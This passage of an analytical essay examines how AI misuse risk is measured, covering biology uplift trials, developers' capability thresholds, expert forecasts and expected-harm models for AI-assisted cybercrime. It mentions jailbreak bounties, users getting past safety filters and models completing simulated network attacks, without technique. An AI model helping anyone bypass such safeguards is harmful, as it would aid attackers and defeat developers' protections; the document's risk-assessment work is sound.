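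There also appears to be no newer laboratory trial with novices. The developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either its new model Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company acknowledges that written plans do not show laboratory skill or whether a protocol would work. By November 2026, Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

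Reflection's comparison can show how much more Beam helps than a model people already have, which is useful when deciding whether to release Beam, but not how much either model helps beyond the internet alone. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of uplift studies. One of them calls such moving baselines a "boiling frog" problem, because they can hide a large total gain.

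### A single dose

The Active Site trial had a control group, random assignment and objective measurements. In these respects it compares well with an animal study. But it tested only one dose, which was access to the leading models of mid-2025. The solvent study had four doses and the BPA mouse study had three.

A trial with only two groups, even one of 10,000 people, would measure the uplift from one generation of models but not the shape of the curve. Uplift might rise steadily as models improve, or it might stay near zero until models stop making one crucial mistake, then jump. A straight line between the two groups would be an assumption, as it is for radiation at low doses.

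Toxicologists extrapolate downward from large doses, but someone who uses the Active Site trial to judge a later model has to extrapolate upward, beyond the strongest dose tested. A toxicologist who had tested the solvent only at doses up to 10 mg would have seen no liver disease and could not have known that 300 mg makes most of the rats ill.

Anthropic's virology trial comes closer to a test of several doses because it compared three models. But the average number of critical failures rose from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then fell with Mythos Preview. The rise may be due to chance, or release order may be a poor measure of dose.

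Hong and colleagues also measured how much each participant used AI, which ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. They say this argues against "a simple dose-response relationship" between access and results. The evidence for that is weak, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those in difficulty may have asked more questions. The estimate was also imprecise. The odds ratio of 1.39 favoured heavier use, but its interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. In any case, amount of use corresponds to exposure, while a capability threshold concerns something more like potency.

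Researchers could run a multi-dose trial by giving each group a model of a different strength. With five groups of 320, it would need 1,600 volunteers. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, so at the same rate a multi-dose trial would cost about $20 million. The actual cost might be lower, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed.

To draw a dose-response curve, researchers would also need a number for each model's strength to put on the horizontal axis, and money wouldn't solve that problem. Benchmark scores are the obvious candidates, but they had led people to expect much more uplift than Active Site found. A trial with several models could at least show whether success in the laboratory rises with benchmark scores, even if the same gap in scores didn't always mean the same gap in strength.

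### A harmless response

These trials also measure a response, success at laboratory tasks, that is only indirectly related to the harm. Active Site chose a virus that can't replicate on its own and is easier to make than influenza. It supplied the laboratory and materials, and it let participants attempt tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to combine them. Hong and colleagues warn that success would not show that someone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

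Most of the forecasters thought success at the core tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to make an influenza virus. No trial has tested this informed guess. European regulators faced a similar gap between BPA's effect on immune cells in mice and actual disease, but they could at least look for disease in other animals. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon to see how well the core tasks predict success.

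The volunteers are also stand-ins, because nobody can recruit a representative sample of would-be attackers. Attackers may be more determined than paid students and may work for much longer than eight weeks, so the trials could understate what they would achieve. But attackers would usually also have to get past a model's safeguards, obtain materials and avoid attention, which could make the trials overstate it. The trials provide no way to tell which effect is larger.

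Finding no uplift on one pathway also does not rule it out on others, as one specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues points out. Researchers have to narrow the task to study it at all, but an official who reads that AI gave "no significant uplift" may easily think the finding covers biological weapons in general.

### Results that arrive late

By Righetti's count, developers released four leading models during the Active Site trial. Participants received two of them partway through, so even the single dose was not constant. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. By November, OpenAI was reporting results for GPT-6 Astra, a much later model than any the participants had used.

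Researchers can quickly rerun a benchmark on a new model, but they have to recruit new people for each uplift trial. Those people will also have more experience with AI than the last group, so a change in the results might come from the users as well as the models.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year rather than for every new model, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trials would be used to check the faster tests that developers apply in between. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers find out exactly where AI helps people in the laboratory and turn those points into a benchmark. If the benchmark then predicted the results of the next trial, its scores would have a measured connection to at least one kind of uplift.

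The main obstacle, according to Righetti, is finding people who can run such trials. Four people worked on Active Site's trial for more than a year. The schedule also depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows unexpected uplift from a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that for copies people have already downloaded, so the evidence on downloadable models would need to come before release.

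Righetti argues that developers should not wait for a trial to prove the danger before building protections, even for a model they can withdraw or restrict. Filters for dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so Righetti wants companies to have them ready and to think in advance about which trial results would lead them to switch the filters on.

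## Biological weapons: how a line was drawn without a curve

Developers had to decide how to protect their models before Active Site's results were available. In May 2025, before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it had not established that the model needed them. This was a precautionary classification under Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently below it.

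The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

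### The trial behind the decision

Anthropic tested how much Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's safety report on the Claude 4 models, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm with biosecurity specialists, graded the plans. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each group's average score by that of the internet-only group.

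| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic thought that an uplift of 5 or more would indicate significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

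The trial was small enough to justify some caution. If the margins in the table are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift is 1.8 to 3.6, so the true figure could easily have been above 2.8. But every participant's plan contained critical failures, with or without Claude's help.

The other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology exercises, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as clearing a model and a score above 80% as evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and thought it substantially increased the risk in some areas, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and below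 Anthropic's warning level of 27.

In its longer report on the safeguards, Anthropic bases the decision on how clearly Opus 4 had outperformed Sonnet 3.7 in key tests. Showing that one model is more capable than another is easier than showing how dangerous either is. The NRC similarly trusted risk assessments more for comparing reactor designs than for estimating absolute probabilities. When it announced the decision, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold. In the meantime, they would use some extra computing and block some legitimate questions, which is a small drawback if going without them might contribute to a pandemic.

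### Where the fivefold level came from

The figures of 5 and 2.8 also appear in the February 2025 safety report on Sonnet 3.7, where Anthropic attributes them to a threat analysis of what uplift would mean in a "real-world" trial. Anthropic considered written plans a substantially weaker proxy but adopted similar levels for them to be conservative. It also said it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates of how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world. The levels therefore seem to come from reasoning about hypothetical attackers, not from trials of models at several strengths.

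Anthropic had little laboratory evidence on how much Claude helps people do biological work. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures. The researchers saw no uplift from Claude, but the group with only internet access did so well that there was little room for improvement.

The research group Epoch AI criticized the levels within weeks of the decision. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object that readers cannot tell where the levels came from and that the grading rubric is unpublished. They also point out that the level signaling significant risk, five times the control group's score of 25%, would require a score of 125%. If the highest possible score is 100%, a group with flawless plans would show an uplift of only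 4, so no model could reach that level.

Deloitte also updated its rubric, after which Sonnet 3.7's uplift was 1.53, down from about 2.1 in the earlier report. That drop is about twice the distance between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 level. The revised rubric may well be better, but a level that analysts set before the revision may not mean the same thing afterwards.

A stable scale would still leave a harder problem, because a ratio of scores is not a ratio of chances of success. If a harmless project has five necessary steps and the score is the chance of getting each step right, a score of 25% means the whole project succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 63%, it succeeds about once in 10. A 2.5-fold uplift in the score would then mean about a hundredfold uplift in the chance of success. But if the model always gives bad advice on one step and the user can't correct it, the project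 always fails, however much the score improves. So applying the "real-world" levels to written plans is not obviously conservative.

Ho and Berg nonetheless concluded that Anthropic's decision was largely justified. They thought the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mostly because the tests revealed so little either way. Anthropic's fivefold level was open to criticism because Anthropic had published it. Ho and Berg noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not stated clear risk levels for their individual tests.

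### From one precaution to a standing rule

OpenAI soon made a similar decision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 paper by Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues, compares how the leading companies have classified their models. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, but treated the model as High as a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while calling that model's biological uplift "modest". Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

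Anthropic made the precaution routine. By February 2026, according to its first risk report on biological weapons, it required the stricter safeguards for every model at least as capable overall as Opus 4. It used automated tests to compare capabilities and did not repeat the planning trial for the newer Opus 4.6. It now reserves such trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. That is a sensible use of money, since a trial is most valuable when its result could change the decision. But it leaves the strongest models, which someone drawing a curve would most need to test, without a measurement on this scale.

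The uncertainty that prompted the original decision also remained. In the same report, Anthropic says it still has "significant uncertainty" about the risk posed by Opus 4 and its successors, because it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It describes its models' contribution to catastrophic risk, with safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible". Righetti (2025) tried to convert capability tests into risk assessments in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Anthropic cites this work when it says that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, but adds that the methods remain very uncertain.

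Anthropic can measure its safeguards more directly than the danger they are meant to reduce. It pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions, and more than 100 people a month try to find one. From May 2025 to February 2026, it learned of no universal jailbreak in public circulation that worked against these safeguards, though it fixed privately reported ones more slowly than it had hoped. These results give some evidence about exposure, because they indicate how hard it is for an attacker to get dangerous help, but they don't show how much harm that help would do.

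### What the thresholds say now

Companies have also revised the wording of their biological thresholds. The table compares the May 2025 versions, reproduced in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, with those that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026.

| Developer | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly assists people with basic scientific backgrounds in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with the online resources of 2023 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or get, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
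| OpenAI ("High") | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Significantly assists someone with few resources, greatly increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

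All three companies are concerned with people who could not make such a weapon unaided. None defines how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", so each developer has to judge that for itself, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The baselines also differ, and a model should show more uplift against the tools of 2021 than against those of 2023. Using a fixed year keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, but that baseline becomes less realistic as everyone's tools improve.

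Google DeepMind's new wording is the closest to a risk threshold, since it refers to expected harm. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires estimating how many attackers would try, how often they would succeed and how many people would die.

Anthropic, by contrast, relied more on judgement. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold, partly because getting the materials is a bigger obstacle than getting the knowledge. Its policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed the threshold. Instead, a developer should make a compelling argument that the model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

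In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said of this lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Its higher threshold covers models that give "significant help" to groups such as expert-backed teams in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic said that this description, taken at face value, already fit Opus 4.7 and many other models. But it considered that reading too literal, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the higher threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

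Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but a threshold is of little use to an outside auditor if the company can disregard its wording once a model meets it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer auditors no better guide at this level. OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that help experts develop novel threats or complete the work without people, but its published tests do not yet apply that definition. Google DeepMind has no second biological threshold.

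By October 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model for everyday tasks, as having the capabilities described in the lower threshold (Anthropic, 2026). It has also concluded that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher threshold.

### Asking people to estimate the response

No one has measured how the frequency of epidemics changes with the abilities of AI models, but 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters have estimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned them for a study published in 2025, before its survey about the Active Site trial. The participants first estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people or does more than $1 trillion in damage. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI models had reached certain abilities or that governments and developers had adopted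 certain safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% a year | 0.38% a year |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% a year | 0.7% a year |

The experts' median rose fivefold, while the superforecasters' nearly doubled. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models, the experts' median fell back to 0.4%. If they are right, a capability threshold that triggers effective safeguards could prevent most of the added risk, provided governments also control the supply of DNA.

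These figures link a level of capability to a frequency of harm, which no uplift trial does. But the respondents estimated both points on the curve using their own judgement, and the two groups disagree considerably about how steep it is.

Some of their forecasts can be checked. Most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists on a written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In the institute's later survey, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would complete Active Site's core laboratory tasks. These errors are in opposite directions, so they do not show whether the estimates of risk should be raised or lowered.

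The estimates of risk are much harder to check. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without one would barely show which estimate is better. Rejecting the higher figure at the usual level of statistical significance would take about 200 years without one. If an epidemic did occur, investigators would have to establish that people had caused it, and then that an AI model had made a difference.

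### Why the calculation stops short of a number

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold from expected harm, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a quantitative one. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that the observed number of attempts is effectively zero. No one has measured the chance that an attack would succeed from beginning to end, and any death toll is hypothetical. So analysts cannot test their estimates against past attacks, which they can do to some extent for cyberattacks.

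Expert elicitation can organize opinions and attach ranges to them, but it can't supply the missing outcomes. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named similar obstacles to measuring uplift, including uncertain biological data, differences between settings and the role of tacit knowledge. Many were still confident that risk could be meaningfully reduced.

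The calculation does show what someone would have to measure. Suppose a project has three necessary steps, with chances of success of 50%, 50% and 1%. The project succeeds once in 400 attempts. A model that makes the first two steps certain increases the overall chance fourfold, but only to 1%. Any further increase has to come from the third step. Anterola and colleagues think that current tests concentrate on steps where knowledge is the main obstacle, and that the best models already get top scores on some of those tests. They want a threshold based on uplift at the steps that still hold attackers back.

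The paper describes how such a threshold could work. Experts would estimate the uplift at each step and the uncertainty in it, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might apply if there was at least a 10% chance that AI had more than doubled an attacker's overall chance of success. But nobody has collected these estimates. The researchers also found no biological test that covers the whole process, has been validated across companies and still leaves room for models to improve.

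The doubling comes from another of Anthropic's trials, where it served as a warning level. In that trial, uplift was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but the samples were small and the published figures had no confidence intervals, so the difference could be noise. Even with better data, someone would still have to justify setting the threshold at a doubling rather than, say, a tripling.

The scale of harm a threshold should cover is also unsettled. The companies' thresholds are mostly about mass casualties, so a threshold based on their scenarios could leave out attacks that already qualify as catastrophic under California's law.

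### Does precaution work like an uncertainty factor?

Toxicologists also act before they have all the evidence. They divide a dose that is harmless in rats by 100, which sets a stricter limit to allow for what they don't know. Anthropic's rule also errs on the side of caution, because a model gets stricter safeguards unless the company can show that the model is sufficiently below the threshold. Both toxicologists and Anthropic can relax their precautions if they get better evidence.

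But an uncertainty factor has to be applied to a measurement. For aspartame, EFSA had a dose from animal studies, which critics could dispute. Anthropic had a ratio of rubric scores, which it compared with levels taken from a threat analysis. No one has observed harm begin at either 2.8 or 5, although the gap between them resembles a safety margin.

An uncertainty factor also shows how much caution the regulator has applied. When EFSA added a factor of 2 for BPA, it explained why, and a critic could argue for 1 or 3. "We could not rule it out" includes no such figure, so a company that puts the chance of having crossed a threshold at 5% could classify its model the same way as one that puts it at 60%.

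The classification also doesn't grow stricter as models become more dangerous. If one chemical harms rats at a tenth of the dose of another, dividing both doses by 100 gives the first a limit one-tenth as high. By contrast, Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4 and the much more capable Mythos Preview, released eleven months later, in the same lower category. To distinguish between them, Anthropic would have to rely on its higher threshold, which it says it does not read literally. If the tests can no longer clear even weak models, the precaution will eventually cover almost every model.

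Finally, EFSA applies its factors to other people's products, whereas Anthropic decides what evidence is enough to clear its own. In May 2025 Anthropic chose the more cautious and more expensive course, but it could have defended the other by pointing out that 2.53 was below 2.8.

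## Cyberattack: an attempt to calculate expected harm

Unlike biological attacks, cyberattacks happen every day, and victims can often estimate the cost of the damage. If researchers can draw anything like a dose-response curve for any kind of AI misuse, they should be able to draw one for cybercrime.

Calculating the expected harm from cyberattacks first requires an estimate of how much harm there is already. Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, partly because security companies have a commercial interest in large numbers. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and then produces a new one. It scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and adds what organisations spend on security.

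By this estimate, individuals lose about $200 billion a year, businesses lose another $200 billion, including the cost of repairs, and additional defences cost about $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to price. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but this includes only losses that victims reported.

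An increase of 0.2% would add $1 billion, the figure in California's law, to the total. An increase of 20% would add $100 billion, an amount some developers treat as a reason for stronger safeguards. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly. Radiation researchers have similar trouble detecting a few extra cancers, but they know how many people in their studies died of cancer.

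### From a test score to a sum of money

Since the totals can't reveal AI's effect, some researchers have tried to calculate it from its parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method that borrows from the fault trees of nuclear engineering. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
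2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done by a success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that measure relevant AI abilities.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI model reached a given level on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total.

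Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Some of these involve ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. In an invented example, ten criminal groups each make 200 ransomware attempts a year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and a success does $0.8 million of damage:

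$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\ \text{million} \approx \$102\ \text{million a year}$$

To see how AI might change this figure, suppose an attack has three necessary steps that each succeed 40% of the time, which gives the same 6.4% chance of success. If an AI model raises the chance for one step to 50%, the chance for the whole attack rises to 8%. Suppose the model also makes the crime easy enough to attract two more groups, and lets every group make 250 attempts.

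$$12 \times 250 \times 0.08 \times \$0.8\ \text{million} = \$192\ \text{million a year}$$

The expected harm nearly doubled, although none of the four factors rose by more than a quarter, because the calculation multiplies them together. Errors multiply too, so if all four could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

### A curve drawn by experts

The fifth step connects capability to harm. Researchers show experts a benchmark task and ask what attackers could achieve with an AI model if this were the hardest task it could solve more than nine times out of ten. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two extremes. After answering for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts discuss their answers and revise them.

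Plotting the answers gives a line that shows how, say, the chance of a successful attack changes with the difficulty of the benchmark task. It has the form of a dose-response curve, but every point on it is an opinion. Murray and colleagues would have liked to calculate risk directly from capability, but they consider the connections too complex.

The researchers tested whether one of their reviewers was paying attention. They gave the reviewer 12 probabilities to check for a world without AI, having secretly falsified three of them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer knows ordinary cybercrime well, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the effect of an AI model that does not exist yet.

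Good experts were also hard to find, and Murray and colleagues recruited nine of the 43 they approached for the cyber study. A single scenario required up to 50 estimates from each person, so the nine experts worked on only one, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the parts of five invented experts.

For the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, which differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

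The shape of the curve also depended on whether the experts were human or simulated. The human experts expected more harm from models that could do harder benchmark tasks. The simulated experts sometimes expected less, although their instructions stated that a model that could do a harder task could also do all the easier ones. The human experts weren't always consistent either. One estimated an AI-assisted value at a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task.

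The best AI models of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. It fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges than those estimated for a world without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

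Murray and colleagues advise against using these numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, as toxicologists could when they compared the European and German limits for BPA. That is a good reason to publish a rough calculation, though some of the numbers toxicologists compare come from animal studies.

The benchmarks were another weak point. Neither of the two in the study tests the ability to deceive people, yet current AI increased the harm most in the scenario involving deceptive emails. The tests also quickly became too easy. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), suggested that its results could provide indicative probabilities for future models from their scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of them in 2025,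 but by July 2026 the best score was about 93%. A curve based on these scores can't distinguish between models that all score close to 100%.

### Where $67.9 billion comes from

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, uses the same kind of multiplication to estimate how much more damage all cybercrime would do each year if anyone could use an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The estimated increase is $67.9 billion, about 14% on top of the existing $500 billion.

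The paper divides cybercrime into ten types, which fall into four broad groups.

| Type of crime | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Account theft and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level attacks | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
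| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Account theft through deceptive messages shows how the calculation works. The paper assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. That makes $80 billion. AI then adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of the additional ones succeed:

$$0.2 \times 80\ \text{million} \times 0.12 \times \$10{,}000 = \$19.2\ \text{billion}$$

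Only two inputs to the calculation come from outside research. One is the $500 billion total, which is an estimate with a tenfold range. The other is Mythos Preview's success rate in a simulated attack on a company network. Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining values themselves, including every number in the account theft example, and say so clearly.

They also chose the values for the world without AI so that the ten types of crime would add up to $500 billion. The match therefore doesn't support the individual values. Half as many account thefts, each costing twice as much, would have given the same total and the same AI effect. Moving $50 billion from small frauds to attacks on large companies would also have kept the total at $500 billion, but it would have changed the harm added by AI, because they assume that AI increases some crimes much more than others. They describe the large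 share of small crimes as a modelling choice, not a finding.

Measured capability has surprisingly little influence on the result. The success rate in the simulated attack, *p*, affects only the two types of crime against large companies. With the paper's other values held fixed, the calculation reduces to a straight line:

$$\text{harm added by AI} = \$49.9\ \text{billion} + \$30\ \text{billion} \times p$$

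| Completed runs of the simulated attack | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

Under the equation, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds almost $50 billion in expected harm. This could make sense, because a model could be useless for taking over a company's network and still write convincing scam messages. But then the simulated attack is the wrong measure of dose for most of the harm. The equation has a slope and an intercept, like a dose-response line, but nobody measured either one.

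The slope depends on treating a 60% success rate in simulation as a 60% success rate against real companies. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate of such an attack by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, which gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the simulated rate. Using 8.4% in the equation would lower the total to about $52 billion. They point out the discrepancy but don't resolve it.

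Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The estimate applies the improved success rate only to the attempts that AI adds, which assumes that existing criminals would not succeed more often by using AI. If the 80 million existing account theft attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, they would do another $16 billion of damage.

#### The billion-dollar comparison

Anterola and colleagues compare their total with $1 billion and conclude that the harm from public access is clearly above that level. The conclusion holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, which would make the added harm $13.6 billion. It would also hold if they had overestimated AI's effect by a factor of 60.

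But the comparison would give the same result for almost any AI model. The $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident, whereas $67.9 billion is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough reference. Because $1 billion is so small relative to all the world's cybercrime, even a model that failed every run of the simulated attack would have an expected harm fifty times that amount. The comparison therefore doesn't help in deciding which models need stronger safeguards.

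*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, is closer to what the law describes. It considers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated the chance that at least one such attack would do $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. When they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build the most powerful software exploits, their median estimate of that chance roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

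These respondents expected a large part of the harm to come from rare disasters, whereas elite attacks account for less than 1% of it in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues. The two studies assume different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. But a small change in the estimated probability of a rare disaster can shift the estimate of expected harm more than everything a developer learns from a benchmark.

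### When defenders use AI too

The $67.9 billion figure covers only AI's help to attackers. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their software before anyone exploits them, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports that defenders have already made significant advances this way.

Anterola and colleagues calculate what would happen if defensive AI cancelled some of the added harm from the more common crimes, the first two groups in their estimate.

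| Share of the added harm from common crimes cancelled | Remaining harm added by AI |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

Even in the last case, the remainder is far above $1 billion. But this test counts only defensive AI's effect on the harm that AI adds. Better software and faster detection would presumably also reduce the $500 billion of cybercrime that would happen anyway. If defensive AI prevented 14% of that crime, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial, but say researchers need more data to find out.

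So it isn't clear whether the curve goes up or down. The NRC refused to base radiation rules on the idea that small doses are good for people, but some of AI's effects on cybercrime are clearly beneficial. The dispute is about whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and for whom. A large bank may repair its systems within days, while a small hospital may have no one to do it.

Murray and colleagues also left new defences out of their calculations because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a while after each new model appears, which is a reason to give defenders early access, but it does not justify leaving new defences out of an estimate for a whole year. The omission also makes the estimate harder to compare with developers' policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), many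 of those policies are concerned with abilities that could shift the balance between attackers and defenders in favour of attackers. Whether an ability does that depends on how much it helps each side.

### Who has access

The estimate depends far more on how a developer releases a model than on the model's test results. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set to 1 for open public access.

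| Release | Exposure factor | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | Near 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Toxicologists also have to estimate exposure, but they can ask people what they eat or measure a chemical in their blood. The factors in this table have no source, and the paper describes them as targets for an auditor to check. If vetting were about three times less effective than the paper assumes, the expected harm from restricted access would also exceed $1 billion.

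For a model like Mythos Preview, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. To check that, an auditor would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users get past the filters, how often criminals take over approved accounts, and how well the developer protects the model from theft. Some of this information may not be public, but companies could collect it much more easily than they could count the attacks a model causes.

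### Two models in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. The AI Security Institute tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. No earlier model had completed it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10, but these results come from different rounds of testing. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that Mythos Preview completed 3 runs. GPT-5.5 completed 2 runs in its first results, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new results for both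 models, including results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| | First result | Result in May |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

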